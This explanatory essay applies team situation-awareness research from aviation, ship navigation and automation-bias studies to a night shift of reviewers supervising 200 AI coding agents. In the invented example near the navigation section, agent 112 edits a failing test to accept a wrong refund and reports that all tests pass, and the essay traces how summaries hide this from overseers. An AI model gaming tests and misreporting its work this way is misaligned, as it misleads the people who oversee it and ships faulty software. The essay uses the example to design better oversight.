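# Team situation awareness in the joint human supervision of AI systems

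## What it means for a team to know what an AI system is doing

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, Paul Salmon writes that the idea emerged in aviation during the First World War. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have since applied it in warships, hospitals and control rooms. Team situation awareness extends the idea to people who work together and depend on one another.

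People often oversee AI in teams. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. They describe, for example, a team in a control centre where each person has assigned responsibilities. Joint supervision means that several people monitor the same AI system or group of systems and have the power to question, correct or stop it.

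In an invented example, a company leaves 200 AI agents to maintain its software overnight. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. These agents look for faults, write corrections, run tests and submit their changes for release. A lead and eight reviewers supervise them. Each reviewer watches the 25 agents that work on one part of the software, such as payments or search, and can pause those agents or reject their changes. The lead can halt all 200.

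### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Most researchers start from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes its three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting their status in the near future.

Suppose one agent has run the same test forty times in ten minutes. At level 1, the search reviewer sees the repeated runs. At level 2, he understands that the agent cannot repair the fault it is working on and that its test runs are using computing capacity other agents need. At level 3, he foresees that the backlog will delay the four o'clock release. If he reached only level 1, he would have no particular reason to act on what he saw.

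What counts as understanding depends on the person's goals. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, point out that an aircrew has little use for its longitude and latitude alone. It needs to know where it is relative to its base or target, and to where it should be. Goals also change. A pilot dodging a missile may forget about the ground and fly into it, so Endsley and Jones want designers to support the goals a person has set aside as well as the current one. Similarly, the search reviewer, busy with his stuck agent, still needs to find out if another agent starts deleting files.

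In a review cited by the National Academies, Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. But Stanton, Salmon and Walker note in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that people can also perform well with poor awareness and badly with good awareness. For example, on a night when the agents make no mistakes, a shift that doesn't understand them will produce the same results as one that does.

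Awareness alone is not enough for control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a 2026 review, also lists the authority to intervene and enough time to act before the harm occurs as requirements for control. A reviewer may know exactly what an agent is about to do but lack permission to stop it.

### What every member needs, and what only one needs

Endsley and Jones adopt an existing definition under which a group is a team only if its members share a common goal, depend on one another and have specific roles. Because the roles differ, each requires different knowledge.

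| Role | Must perceive | Must understand | Must project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer | What the 25 agents are doing, what they have changed, which tests have failed | Whether a change is safe for this part of the software, and which other parts depend on it | Which agents will soon need attention, and what a change will do once it is live |
| Lead | Which reviewers are busy or away, which problems are open | Whether faults in several parts have one cause, and whether the reviewers can still keep up | Whether to slow or halt the agents, and what the day shift will inherit |
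| All nine | Orders that bind the whole shift, and who is on duty | What an order forbids | How colleagues will act on it |

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every team member has the situation awareness that his or her own responsibilities require. In an example from Endsley and Jones, the commander and co-pilot of an aircraft both need a piece of information, but only the co-pilot has it. Even if the co-pilot knows it perfectly, the team's awareness is deficient because the commander has to act on the information and lacks it.

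At two o'clock on the night shift, an order arrives that no change may go live until engineers finish repairing a central database. All nine people on the shift need to know this. The lead and seven reviewers read the order, but the payments reviewer is on the telephone and misses it. At twenty past two, she approves a change to the refund software. The other eight knew about the freeze, but they didn't prevent the error because none of them was approving that change. Averaging what the nine knew would make the team look excellent, and so would listing everything that at least one of them knew.

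Some facts matter to only one member of the team. Suppose an agent working on search is testing its changes against a three-day-old copy of the data, so some of its tests will fail harmlessly all night. The search reviewer must know this, or he may stop a healthy agent. The other eight members don't need to know. Endsley and Jones warn that sharing every detail of each person's job creates noise that everyone must sort through. A notice about a freeze, for example, is easier to miss among forty notices about old test data. Who needs the fact depends on who is responsible for the search agents at the time, so a colleague who covers them for half an hour needs it for that half hour.

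### Shared and distributed awareness

Shared situation awareness is the narrower concept, covering only the part of the team's awareness that two or more members both need and hold in the same form. Endsley and Jones illustrate it with the two-man crew of an F-15E fighter-bomber. If the pilot and the weapons officer have different ideas of where the target is, they may release the weapons at the wrong moment. Such differences can arise even when people receive the same message. Of two reviewers who read the freeze order, one may think it covers only new changes and the other that it also covers changes already in the queue. This difference at least gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. Endsley and Jones consider it most dangerous when both members hold the same false belief, because they are then unlikely to notice the problem until an outside event reveals it, such as a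 cockpit alarm for a mountain that should not be on the route. If all nine people wrongly believe that the release software enforces the freeze automatically, nobody will ask whether it does, and the team will have no situation awareness on this point even though its members' awareness is fully shared by the definition.

The theory of distributed situation awareness instead locates awareness in the whole system of people and equipment. Stanton and colleagues hold that no member has the complete picture and that members do not need identical ones. Each member's view is shaped by their task and experience, and the system works when these views are compatible. An instruction from air traffic control, for example, means one thing to the pilot who is flying and another to the pilot who is monitoring. On the night shift, the release log contains the version of each program now in use, the search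 reviewer knows about the old data, and the lead knows which reviewers are struggling; safe operation depends on the connections among them. Salmon concludes that systems, not individuals, lose situation awareness, so an investigator should look for the exchange of information that failed. Endsley and Jones, by contrast, place awareness only in human minds. *Is it really better to share* takes up the question of whether team members share one picture or hold different but compatible ones, which remains in dispute. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Endsley and Jones never wanted everything shared. But it affects whether an investigator of the refund error looks at the payments reviewer or at the notice system, which did not show that one reader was missing.

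The word "distributed" can be confusing because Endsley and Jones also use it to describe teams, meaning only that distance, time or some obstacle separates the members.

### Knowledge that people bring with them

A person needs a mental model to interpret a number on a screen. A mental model is an understanding of what a system is for and how it works, good enough to explain what the system is doing now and predict what it will do next. This knowledge persists over time, whereas situation awareness concerns the present moment. For example, a reviewer's mental model might include the fact that these agents sometimes change a test that keeps failing instead of fixing the fault, while her situation awareness includes the fact that agent 112 did so a minute ago.

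A shared mental model is team members' common knowledge of the system, the task and each other's roles, which they use to predict events. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that teams build team situation awareness from these models as events unfold. Endsley and Jones argue that two people who receive the same data and interpret it through similar models will reach much the same conclusions without having to talk. They cite a 1991 study by Mosier and Chidester in which the better aircrews communicated less often than the poorer ones, and suggest shared mental models as the likely reason. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell what the crews were thinking from how often they communicated.

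It is less clear how much the members' mental models should overlap. Endsley and Jones report that the researcher Duffy questioned the need for several members if they all think alike. They grant that the models need to match only enough for each member to follow and foresee the actions that affect his or her own work. An exercise they describe, run by Taylor, Endsley and Henderson in 1996, illustrates the risk of thinking alike. Each team had to search for a set of objects, act out a bombing raid and reach a pick-up point by a fixed time, and the organisers had built in traps where events departed from the instructions. Some teams first watched a video that walked them through the mission. These teams did very well while events followed the video, but they were far more likely than the others to fall into the traps. Reviewers who train together on recordings of normal agent behaviour might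 likewise do well when an agent behaves normally but miss departures from the norm. This is an inference from a field exercise in which nobody was supervising an AI.

The theory of distributed awareness draws on distributed cognition, the broader idea that people, tools and procedures can together remember, compute and decide, so the whole system is the unit to study. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins set out the theory of distributed cognition in an influential book, *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). In an article from the same year, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, he analysed a memory task in an airliner and argued that the cognitive properties of the whole cockpit can differ radically from those of the people inside it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh add that something belongs to a cognitive process because of the function it performs there, wherever it is located. A ship's bridge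 can therefore be the unit of analysis, as it was in Hutchins's fieldwork on a US Navy vessel.

In practice, the night shift can know which agents have access to customers' card numbers even if no reviewer could list them from memory. It is enough that the company keeps a register and the payments reviewer knows how to search it. If the register is out of date, the shift will get the answer wrong although nobody on it has forgotten anything. This does not mean that the register is itself aware, and Endsley's test, whether each person has what his or her job requires, still applies to the reviewer who reads it.

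### Supervising an AI, and working beside one

Much recent writing treats the AI itself as a member of the team. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describe people and AI agents coordinating their actions toward shared goals, and extend Endsley's model to cover both. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) builds on the same model for agents whose behaviour is more open-ended. The central concern in this work is how humans and machines come to share an understanding of the situation.

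In joint supervision, the team consists of the people, who need to know what the AI is doing. When an agent reports that it has fixed a fault, the report is evidence for a reviewer to check. Agreement between the reviewer and the agent is not a goal in itself, since the agent may be wrong. Lou and colleagues give reasons to distinguish this arrangement from one in which the AI is a team member, because an AI cannot bear full responsibility for a decision and its output may mislead people by catering to what they expect.

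The separation is between roles, and one person can hold both. Gaube and colleagues mention a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also corrects its errors. Naikar and colleagues (2023) challenge the separation more strongly in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*. They argue that in unpredictable conditions people will have to solve problems together with AI systems, because watching and stepping in will not be enough. They may be right about how the work will change, but someone who solves problems with an agent may also have to decide whether to stop it, and working with the agent may not by itself give them the knowledge of it they need to decide.

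The National Academies describe "on-the-loop" control, in which a system works too fast, or on too much material, for people to be expected to catch errors before they occur. People can still switch the system off or change how it behaves. A reviewer with 25 agents is probably in this position for much of the night, and a lot of what she needs to know is about things that have already happened.

### The missing colleague

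Naikar and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that standard models of how people deal with automation mostly assume one human and one machine. Any account of AI supervision would naturally draw on this research. An influential scheme from 1951 assigns each task to whichever of the two is better at it. A later scale has ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. At some intermediate levels, a machine proposes an action and a human approves or vetoes it. Both focus on a single, narrowly defined task. The large majority of newer studies of human-machine teams still pair an individual with a machine.

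The scale doesn't specify which human does the vetoing. If a change to the refund software also affects customer accounts, either of two reviewers could stop it, and each may assume that the other has checked it. Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to an AI system used in hiring. Once they had written down the roles and decision thresholds, they saw a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two designated overseers. This example comes directly from work on AI oversight, but it was an exercise on paper and doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

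The older research is still useful, as Naikar and colleagues themselves accept. It has shown that people who monitor automation tend to have difficulty noticing a malfunction, understanding it and stepping in effectively. Each of the eight reviewers is still one person in front of a screen, and there is no obvious reason why having seven colleagues would remove these difficulties. The one-person studies don't cover what information passes, or fails to pass, between the reviewers.

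### Why study ships

The better records of teams supervising automated equipment come from places where crews have done it together for decades. Two examples are a ship's bridge, where the crew navigates and steers, and a warship's combat information center, where a crew combines sensor data, identifies contacts, and advises on or orders the use of weapons. The people in both have assigned stations and different information, see much of the outside world through instruments, and must often act before they are certain. A night shift supervising AI agents works under broadly similar conditions. Laboratory teams are easier to compare with one another, but Endsley and Jones caution that many such experiments used small, artificially assembled groups on one fairly simple task, which limits what can be concluded from them about crews in combat.

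Findings from other kinds of teamwork do not necessarily apply to the supervision of AI systems, even when the work is structured similarly. The National Academies judge that models of awareness in human teams may help to explain teams that include AI, but in the same chapter they call for research on how much shared awareness such work requires and on what happens when people and machines operate at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues write that the signs of trouble in an AI system are often probabilistic, may drift over time and may emerge only when someone looks at many outputs together. A second sensor can confirm the position of a radar contact, but an agent's correction to a program may look right line by line and still be wrong for the program's purpose.

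So each finding needs its own argument about what caused the effect at sea or in the air and whether that cause is present when people oversee AI. The case of the co-pilot who knows something the commander doesn't applies almost unchanged, because it depends only on a division of labour. Endsley and Jones also observe that an aircrew picks up a good deal of common information simply from sitting in the same aircraft, through its vibration and engine pitch. This applies less well to overseeing AI, because two hundred software agents make no sound, and whatever the nine people learn about them together has to come through a screen or from a colleague.

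## How a ship's bridge team works out where the ship is

In the 1980s, up to ten crew members on a US Navy ship worked together to find its position as it came into harbour, and they did much of the work aloud. Edwin Hutchins, then a civilian scientist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, went aboard and recorded them. In *Cognition in the Wild*, he follows each piece of information as it changes from a reading on a scale to a spoken number, a written entry and a pencil line, and asks what each person along the way must do with it. He calls the ship, a helicopter carrier, by the pseudonym *Palau* and changes the crew's names too, but the conversations come from audio recordings.

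In open water, one person usually works out the ship's position. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a team takes over near land, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre and the calculations can be too much for one person.

### From the landmark to the chart

The team works out the ship's position about every three minutes, and each result is called a fix. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes the routine step by step. The team works from bearings. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, measured in degrees clockwise from north, so 090 is due east.

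Someone at the chart table picks three landmarks. Lee and Sanquist (2000), in *Augmenting the Operator Function Model with Cognitive Operations*, note that good landmarks are easy to find on the chart and lie in well-separated directions, ideally close to a right angle apart. At this stage, the people at the table have only a printed symbol and a name for each landmark. Any of them can spot a poor choice, such as two towers in nearly the same direction, but they can't tell whether the people outside will recognise the right tower.

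The bearing operators stand on either side of the ship. Each has an alidade, a telescopic sight that shows a compass scale along with the view. On a signal over the intercom, they line up the landmarks and read off each bearing as a three-digit number. Only the operator sees both the landmark and the number, so if he sights the wrong tower or misreads the scale, nobody else can tell at that point. He may not notice either, because he can do his job without thinking of a bearing such as 225 as a direction.

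The operator reports the bearing over the intercom. Everyone on the line can hear it, but only for a second or two, and two operators who speak at once can drown each other out. The recorder, on the bridge, writes the number in the log and repeats it aloud for the plotter, so anyone who heard "two two five" can object if the recorder says "two five two". The log also keeps earlier bearings, so the recorder can compare the new one with the bearing to the same landmark three minutes earlier and question a sudden jump.

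The plotter sets the angle on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart from the landmark's symbol. The ship should be somewhere on that line. Drawing the line turns the number back into a direction, and everyone at the table can see whether the line passes near where they expected the ship to be.

That expectation comes from dead reckoning, projecting the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The three-minute interval makes the arithmetic easy. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, describes how dividing the distance travelled by 100 gives the speed in knots. The distance is in yards, so a ship that has moved 1,000 yards since the last fix is making about 10 knots and, if nothing changes, will move another 1,000 yards by the next fix. Lee and Sanquist point out that if the next fix falls somewhere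 else, the ship has strayed from its course or somebody has made a mistake in measuring or projecting. In each cycle, another crew member measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the depth on the chart.

The navigator and an assistant supervise all of this, but Keller and Bazerman observe that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

### Three lines that fail to meet

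Two lines that aren't parallel will cross at a point even if one of them is badly wrong, so a third line gives the team a check. The three lines almost never meet at a single point, because the ship moves between sightings and nobody reads a scale perfectly, so they enclose a small triangle. Seifert and Hutchins explain that an error in any one of the bearings makes the triangle larger.

Suppose a water tower stands 2,000 yards due north of the ship, a lighthouse 2,000 yards due east, and a radio mast about 2,800 yards to the southwest. The correct bearings are 000, 090 and 225, but the operator on the port side misreads the mast as 228. On the chart, the tower's line and the lighthouse's line cross at the ship's true position. The mast's line crosses the tower's line about 200 yards south of that point and the lighthouse's line about 220 yards east of it. The three lines form a triangle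 with sides of roughly 200, 220 and 300 yards. An error of one degree would have produced sides of about 70, 70 and 100 yards. If the recorder had swapped two digits and written 252, two of the sides would be more than 4,000 yards long.

The plotter can see from the triangle that something is wrong, but not which line is off. If he marks the ship in the middle of the triangle, his mark will be about 100 yards from its actual position. He does better to ask for the bearings again, or to check which corner is closest to the position he projected three minutes ago.

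A fix can be wrong even when the triangle is small. An equal compass error in all three bearings usually enlarges the triangle, but if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines still meet at a single, wrong point. Three readings that share a source of error can therefore agree with each other and all be wrong.

### Learning the neighbouring job

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams closely on several ships. Individuals made surprisingly many mistakes, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. All the teams did their work satisfactorily, and an observer who saw only their results would not have suspected many mistakes.

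They argue that to catch a mistake, a person must be able to see or hear some sign of it, know enough to recognise it, and be paying attention. The mistakes people notice also depend on how they think about the information. For example, the plotter has to turn 228 back into a direction, so he can see that it's implausible even though the operator who read it could not.

The knowledge comes from the way sailors advance. They start with the simplest jobs, collecting readings, and move on to processing them. Bearings pass through the team in the same order, so a strange number reaches a plotter who used to take bearings and remembers how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins say that nobody appears to have planned this. The knowledge is uneven, though, so a new operator who has never plotted a fix is poorly placed to question the plotter.

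In one case, a ship lay directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by four. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the harbour entrance. A more experienced man saw at once that the ship could not carry on to that point and be home in time. The novice should have worked out how long the trip back would take from the present position and subtracted that from the four hours. The ship could then go west for half of the remaining time. For example, if the harbour were an hour away, the ship could go west for an hour and a half and then need two and a half hours to return. The experienced man recognised the mistake from the marks on the chart because he knew the calculation and could guess what the novice was trying to do.

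Some ships also assign an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the process without doing any of the calculations. The evaluator is a reliable observer, but the team loses a skilled worker, and Seifert and Hutchins found that the evaluator often detects errors later than someone checking during the work would. They discuss a similar trade-off in the design of the operators' compass display. Showing the full circle would remind an operator that his number is a direction, which might help him catch more of his own mistakes. But if he knows roughly what the number should be, he may also be more inclined to see that number even when the display shows a different one.

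### The Palau loses steam

As the Palau entered San Diego harbour, its steam plant failed and the ship lost power. The gyrocompass, which had supplied true north to the sights on both sides of the ship, went with it. The operators could still measure the angle between the bow and a landmark, called a relative bearing, but the plotter couldn't draw a line from that alone. For each landmark, someone now had to add four numbers:

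true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

The heading came from a magnetic compass. Deviation is the error that the ship's iron causes in the compass, and variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north.

The crew had no practised way of sharing out this arithmetic. In Hutchins's account, the plotter first did it in his head, but after the twelfth calculation he couldn't keep up and got a calculator. During the sixteenth he handed it to the recorder and told him what to add. The calculator changed who did what, but it didn't make them faster or more accurate. They left deviation out of the first twenty-four calculations, until they realised that the omission was causing large errors. Each man tended to start from the number he already had. The recorder heard the relative bearings from the operators, and the plotter got the heading from the compass.

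After thirty-odd calculations, the team settled on adding heading, deviation and variation first and reusing the sum for all three landmarks. If the heading is 030, the deviation 1 and the variation 14, the sum is 045. Relative bearings of 050, 100 and 290 then become 095, 145 and 335 with one addition each. This reduces the additions per fix from nine to five. Around the 42nd calculation, the men began to call the intermediate sum the "total".

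No designer chose this arrangement, although one might well have. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) argues that some of the changes were deliberate, but that the new division of mental labour arose as each man adjusted to what looked like his own immediate task. On this view, the two were working in the new pattern before either understood it. The order of events supports him, since the men were in the habit of computing a total before they used the word "total". It is harder to show that nobody had thought of the arrangement beforehand, because a man who sees a shortcut in an emergency may take it without saying so. Hutchins describes the search as rather chaotic, and the crew used a worse method for a good part of an emergency close to shore before reaching a good one.

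### How much rests on a few voyages

The studies draw on few ships. Seifert and Hutchins made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded both audio and video on a third. *Robust Embodied Navigation* describes a later analysis of how the team coped with disruption, but that analysis used Hutchins's existing videos. The finding that teams caught virtually all their errors also depends on the observers, who could not count errors they missed themselves.

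A mariners' forum thread provides a little independent support for Hutchins's chapter, *The Technology of Team Navigation*. One contributor writes that the chapter matches what he saw on US Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987. He adds that a separate team in the combat information center plotted the position by radar at the same time, as a comparison and a backup. Merchant ships have fewer people. *The American Practical Navigator*, a navigation manual, notes that a civilian navigator must often take the bearings and plot them himself, which leaves no colleague to overhear a wrong number.

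The routine was also stable. Navigators had refined it over centuries, and the crew understood its instruments well. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, complains that Hutchins says too little about the work done outside the ship. Surveyors and engineers had put up the landmarks and drawn the charts so that the two would match. The triangle works as a check because the lighthouse is where the chart shows it, and people who supervise newer systems may have no reference that reliable.

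### One position, copied several times

Satellite positioning removed most of the work of plotting a ship's position by hand. An electronic chart can take the position from the Global Positioning System (GPS) and display it continuously, and Lee and Sanquist describe proposals to cut the bridge crew from as many as four people to one. They compared the two ways of working by observing voyages and interviewing experts. Taking bearings and plotting them by hand is slow, but other people can see it happening, and anyone who looks at the chart can judge how good the fix is. On the electronic systems of that time, the position depended entirely on the satellite signal. These systems often showed signal quality as a number that many mariners didn't understand, and the line showing the ship's past track could vanish when someone changed the scale. Their analysis identifies ways such a system could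 fail but doesn't measure how often it caused accidents, and designs have changed since 2000.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows how such a failure can develop. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reconstruct it from the crew's point of view. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within the hour, the cable between the GPS antenna and its receiver came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, gave a wristwatch-like beep lasting less than a second, and added two codes to its display. The display stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, and the codes were about a sixth the size of the position figures. The officers, busy with the departure, noticed neither the beep nor the codes.

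To guard against bad positions, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed too much from it. But the autopilot regularly updated that estimate with data from the GPS receiver, which labelled its own dead-reckoned positions as valid. The autopilot was therefore comparing two copies of the same calculation, which agreed for the whole voyage while the wind and current pushed the ship off course.

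Every hour the officers compared the position on the radar map with the one on the paper chart, but both came from the GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation receiver stood nearby, and several officers said they had looked at it, but they never plotted its positions. On the second evening the chief officer saw a radar echo exactly where the map showed the buoy he expected. It came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the expected one, and glare from the sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The officer who relieved him at eight o'clock continued from the same wrong position. The captain had come to the bridge several times without correcting anything, which may have further reassured everyone. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25, 17 nautical miles from where the crew believed it was. None of the more than 1,000 passengers were hurt.

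US investigators called the accident a "single-point catastrophic failure" and listed the opportunities the crew missed. Lützhöft and Dekker object that this judges the officers in hindsight, and that nothing they saw at the time looked to them like a warning. Their objection is persuasive for most of the voyage, but less so for the last hours, when the second officer told the captain he had sighted the next buoy although he hadn't.

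The Royal Majesty's crew used a paper chart, but it didn't prevent the grounding. On the Palau, each line on the chart came from someone sighting a different object on shore, so an error could show up as a larger triangle where the lines crossed. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted neat fixes from a single source, so they had no triangle that could reveal an error.

### Following a repair through the night shift

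None of this evidence comes from people overseeing AI, but the night shift from the earlier example can use Hutchins's method. Suppose agent 112 is repairing the refund software and one test keeps failing. The agent edits the test so that it accepts the wrong refund, then submits the repair.

| Where the information is | What form it takes | Who can check it there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
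| Agent's log | 3,000 lines, one of which records the edit to the test | Anyone who opens the log | Possibly the reason for the edit |
| Automatic summary | "Refund fault fixed, all 214 tests pass" | The payments reviewer | The edit |
| Dashboard | A green square | The payments reviewer and the lead | What the agent changed |
| Reviewer | A memory of 25 green squares | Nobody, until she speaks | Which agents she examined closely |
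| Lead | A message: "Payments is fine" | The lead | Whether she checked the work or only saw no alarm |

On the Palau, the misread bearing became easier to notice as it moved through the team. It began as a number that only one man could check and ended as a large triangle that everyone at the table could see. The agent's edit becomes harder to notice as information is passed along. Anyone who reads the right line of the log can see it, but once the summary leaves it out, nobody further along can recover it without going back to the log. No human is listening when the log is turned into a summary, either. The first thing a person says is "Payments is fine", which gives a colleague who overhears it no reason to object.

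Adding more displays would not help much if they all draw on the same log. The summary, the green square and the count of passed tests would agree for the same reason that the Royal Majesty's autopilot agreed with its receiver. The shift needs more independent sources, closer to a navigator's three landmarks. The company could take the list of changed files from the system that stores the code, run the original tests on a machine that the agent can't alter, and compare both with the agent's account. If the agent reports that every test passes but the original test fails, the reviewer can see the discrepancy. Sending every log entry to all nine people would be a poor substitute, and Hutchins's computer simulations suggest that more communication does not always improve a group's results.

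The reviewers on the shift may have some of the overlapping knowledge that the Palau's bridge team had. A reviewer who spent years repairing refund software by hand knows that a programmer under pressure will sometimes change the test, so she may think to look for that. A reviewer who joined after the agents took over the repairs would have to learn this another way. Either could open agent 112's log at any time, but each also has 24 other agents to watch.

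## How attention is divided among several watchers

Suppose the company gives agent 112 a second reviewer, so that two people check every repair it submits. This is human redundancy, which means having two or more people check the same thing, at the same time or one after the other. If each person has a probability p of catching a fault, and n people check independently, the probability that at least one of them catches it is

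1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n people independently catches a fault with probability p, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.7, one person catches 70% of faults, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same figures and warns that people who duplicate each other's work are rarely independent.

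### Why two checkers are rarely independent

Social loafing is putting less effort into a task because others share it. If one careful reviewer would catch about 70% of faults, two reviewers who each relax and catch only 45% do no better together, since 1 − 0.55² is also about 70%. The company then gains nothing by paying the second person. Three reviewers would lose their advantage over one careful reviewer if each caught only about 33%.

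The second reviewer may also lean on the first. In that case the pair catches

p₁ + (1 − p₁) × q

where p₁ is the first reviewer's detection rate and q is the second reviewer's chance of catching a fault that the first one missed. For an independent second reviewer q is 0.7 and the total is 91%. If he sees that a colleague has approved the repair and only skims it, q might fall to 0.2, and the pair catches 76%. His own record wouldn't reveal this. He would confirm the 70% of faults that his colleague had flagged and add another 6%, so on paper he would look like the better reviewer.

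Even two diligent reviewers will tend to miss the same faults if some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose 60% of faults are obvious and 40% are subtle, and each reviewer catches 95% of the obvious ones and 32.5% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 70% of all faults, but together they catch about 82%, because the second reviewer mostly finds obvious faults that the first already caught.

### Flight crews with an imperfect aid

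Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of looking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center studied it in a simple flight simulation. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid could prompt them to press the buttons.

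In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka first compared students with and without the aid. The aid gave no prompt for six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events and the others to about 84.

In the next experiment, Skitka compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. She told everyone that the aid could err but the gauges and map could not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong prompts. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong prompts. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If each person missed 31% of such events independently, both members of a crew would miss the same event only about 10% of the time,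 or 0.6 of the six. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), reports that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of mistake.

Skitka also tested remedies. Students taught about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every prompt nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen helped significantly. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

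The co-pilots in this study were at some disadvantage because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which imitated a co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. An abnormal gauge reading went back to normal after ten seconds, so a co-pilot who noticed it had to get the pilot to act within that time. Some misses may therefore have been failures to pass information along. A companion study at NASA Ames used professional pilots and also found automation bias in crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

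### Counting how often people look

The flight studies recorded whether anyone responded, which is only indirect evidence of effort. Domeinski, Cymek, Manzey and colleagues in Berlin measured effort more directly by counting how often people checked the automation's decisions. Their participants had three tasks in a simulated chemical plant control room, including watching a highly reliable automated process.

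In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey randomly assigned 36 people to monitor and cross-check automation alone or in pairs. They told those in pairs that a crewmate would watch the same process at the same time and that both were responsible for it. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 people into three groups in a similar simulation. Both samples were small. Cymek reviewed the chemical-plant studies that tracked cross-checks and reports that people checked less when they had a partner. In one study, the decline was so large that the number of decisions checked by at least one partner did not differ significantly from the number checked by a person working alone.

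*Redundant Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people monitored automation alone or in pairs. People in pairs who expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Their combined result was no better than one person's. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

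A 25% drop may not be enough to cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone alone finds 70% of failures, a 25% drop leaves 52.5%, and two independent people at that rate would together still find 77%. The gain disappears only if a person alone finds almost 90%. If the solo rate was lower, the partners must have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to show a modest gain.

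### Hiding the first verdict

The two people in the control room worked at the same time. Software reviewers often work one after the other, so the company must decide whether the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. If not, the second check is called blinded. Cymek's two experiments from 2024 tested both arrangements.

Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. The images contained the letter F as a distraction, and only a tenth contained an E. Participants had to move a small sharpening tool over an image to see anything in it, so Cymek could record how much of each image they searched and for how long. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two, but their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

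In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector saw the other's marks, and participants knew that only the joint result would count. Cymek found no loafing, although these conditions seem likely to encourage it. People working alone and first inspectors searched 89% of the image area, and second inspectors searched 87%. Each block of 80 images held nine targets, of which a person alone found 3.58 on average and a pair found 6.38. Pairs raised more false alarms, three over the whole session compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

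Cymek notes that the pairs detected 71% of targets, slightly more than the 65% that the formula predicts for two independent people who each perform like those working alone. But the inspectors in pairs individually found a few more targets than the people working alone, though the difference could be chance. With their own rates, the formula predicts about 73%, slightly more than they achieved, so the result doesn't show that the partners complemented each other unusually well.

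In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were always right for the first 240 images and absent for the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Of the nine targets in the last 80 images, second inspectors found 3.05 on average and people working alone found 3.21, which is practically the same. The combined pairs found 6.06.

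Second inspectors who could see marks did about as well as people working alone. The result was less favourable in an earlier pair of experiments, where participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less and found fewer defects, and they didn't use the time they saved to do more of the task that was theirs alone. This loafing did not appear when the verdicts were hidden. In both arrangements, however, the pairs found more defects than people working alone.

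### When the second person is worth having

The results may differ partly because participants in some experiments had other work to do. A person with three tasks has a reason to save effort on the one that somebody else has already done. Cymek suggests this explanation but notes that the experiments also differed in other ways. The night shift resembles the busier experiments because each reviewer has 25 agents to supervise.

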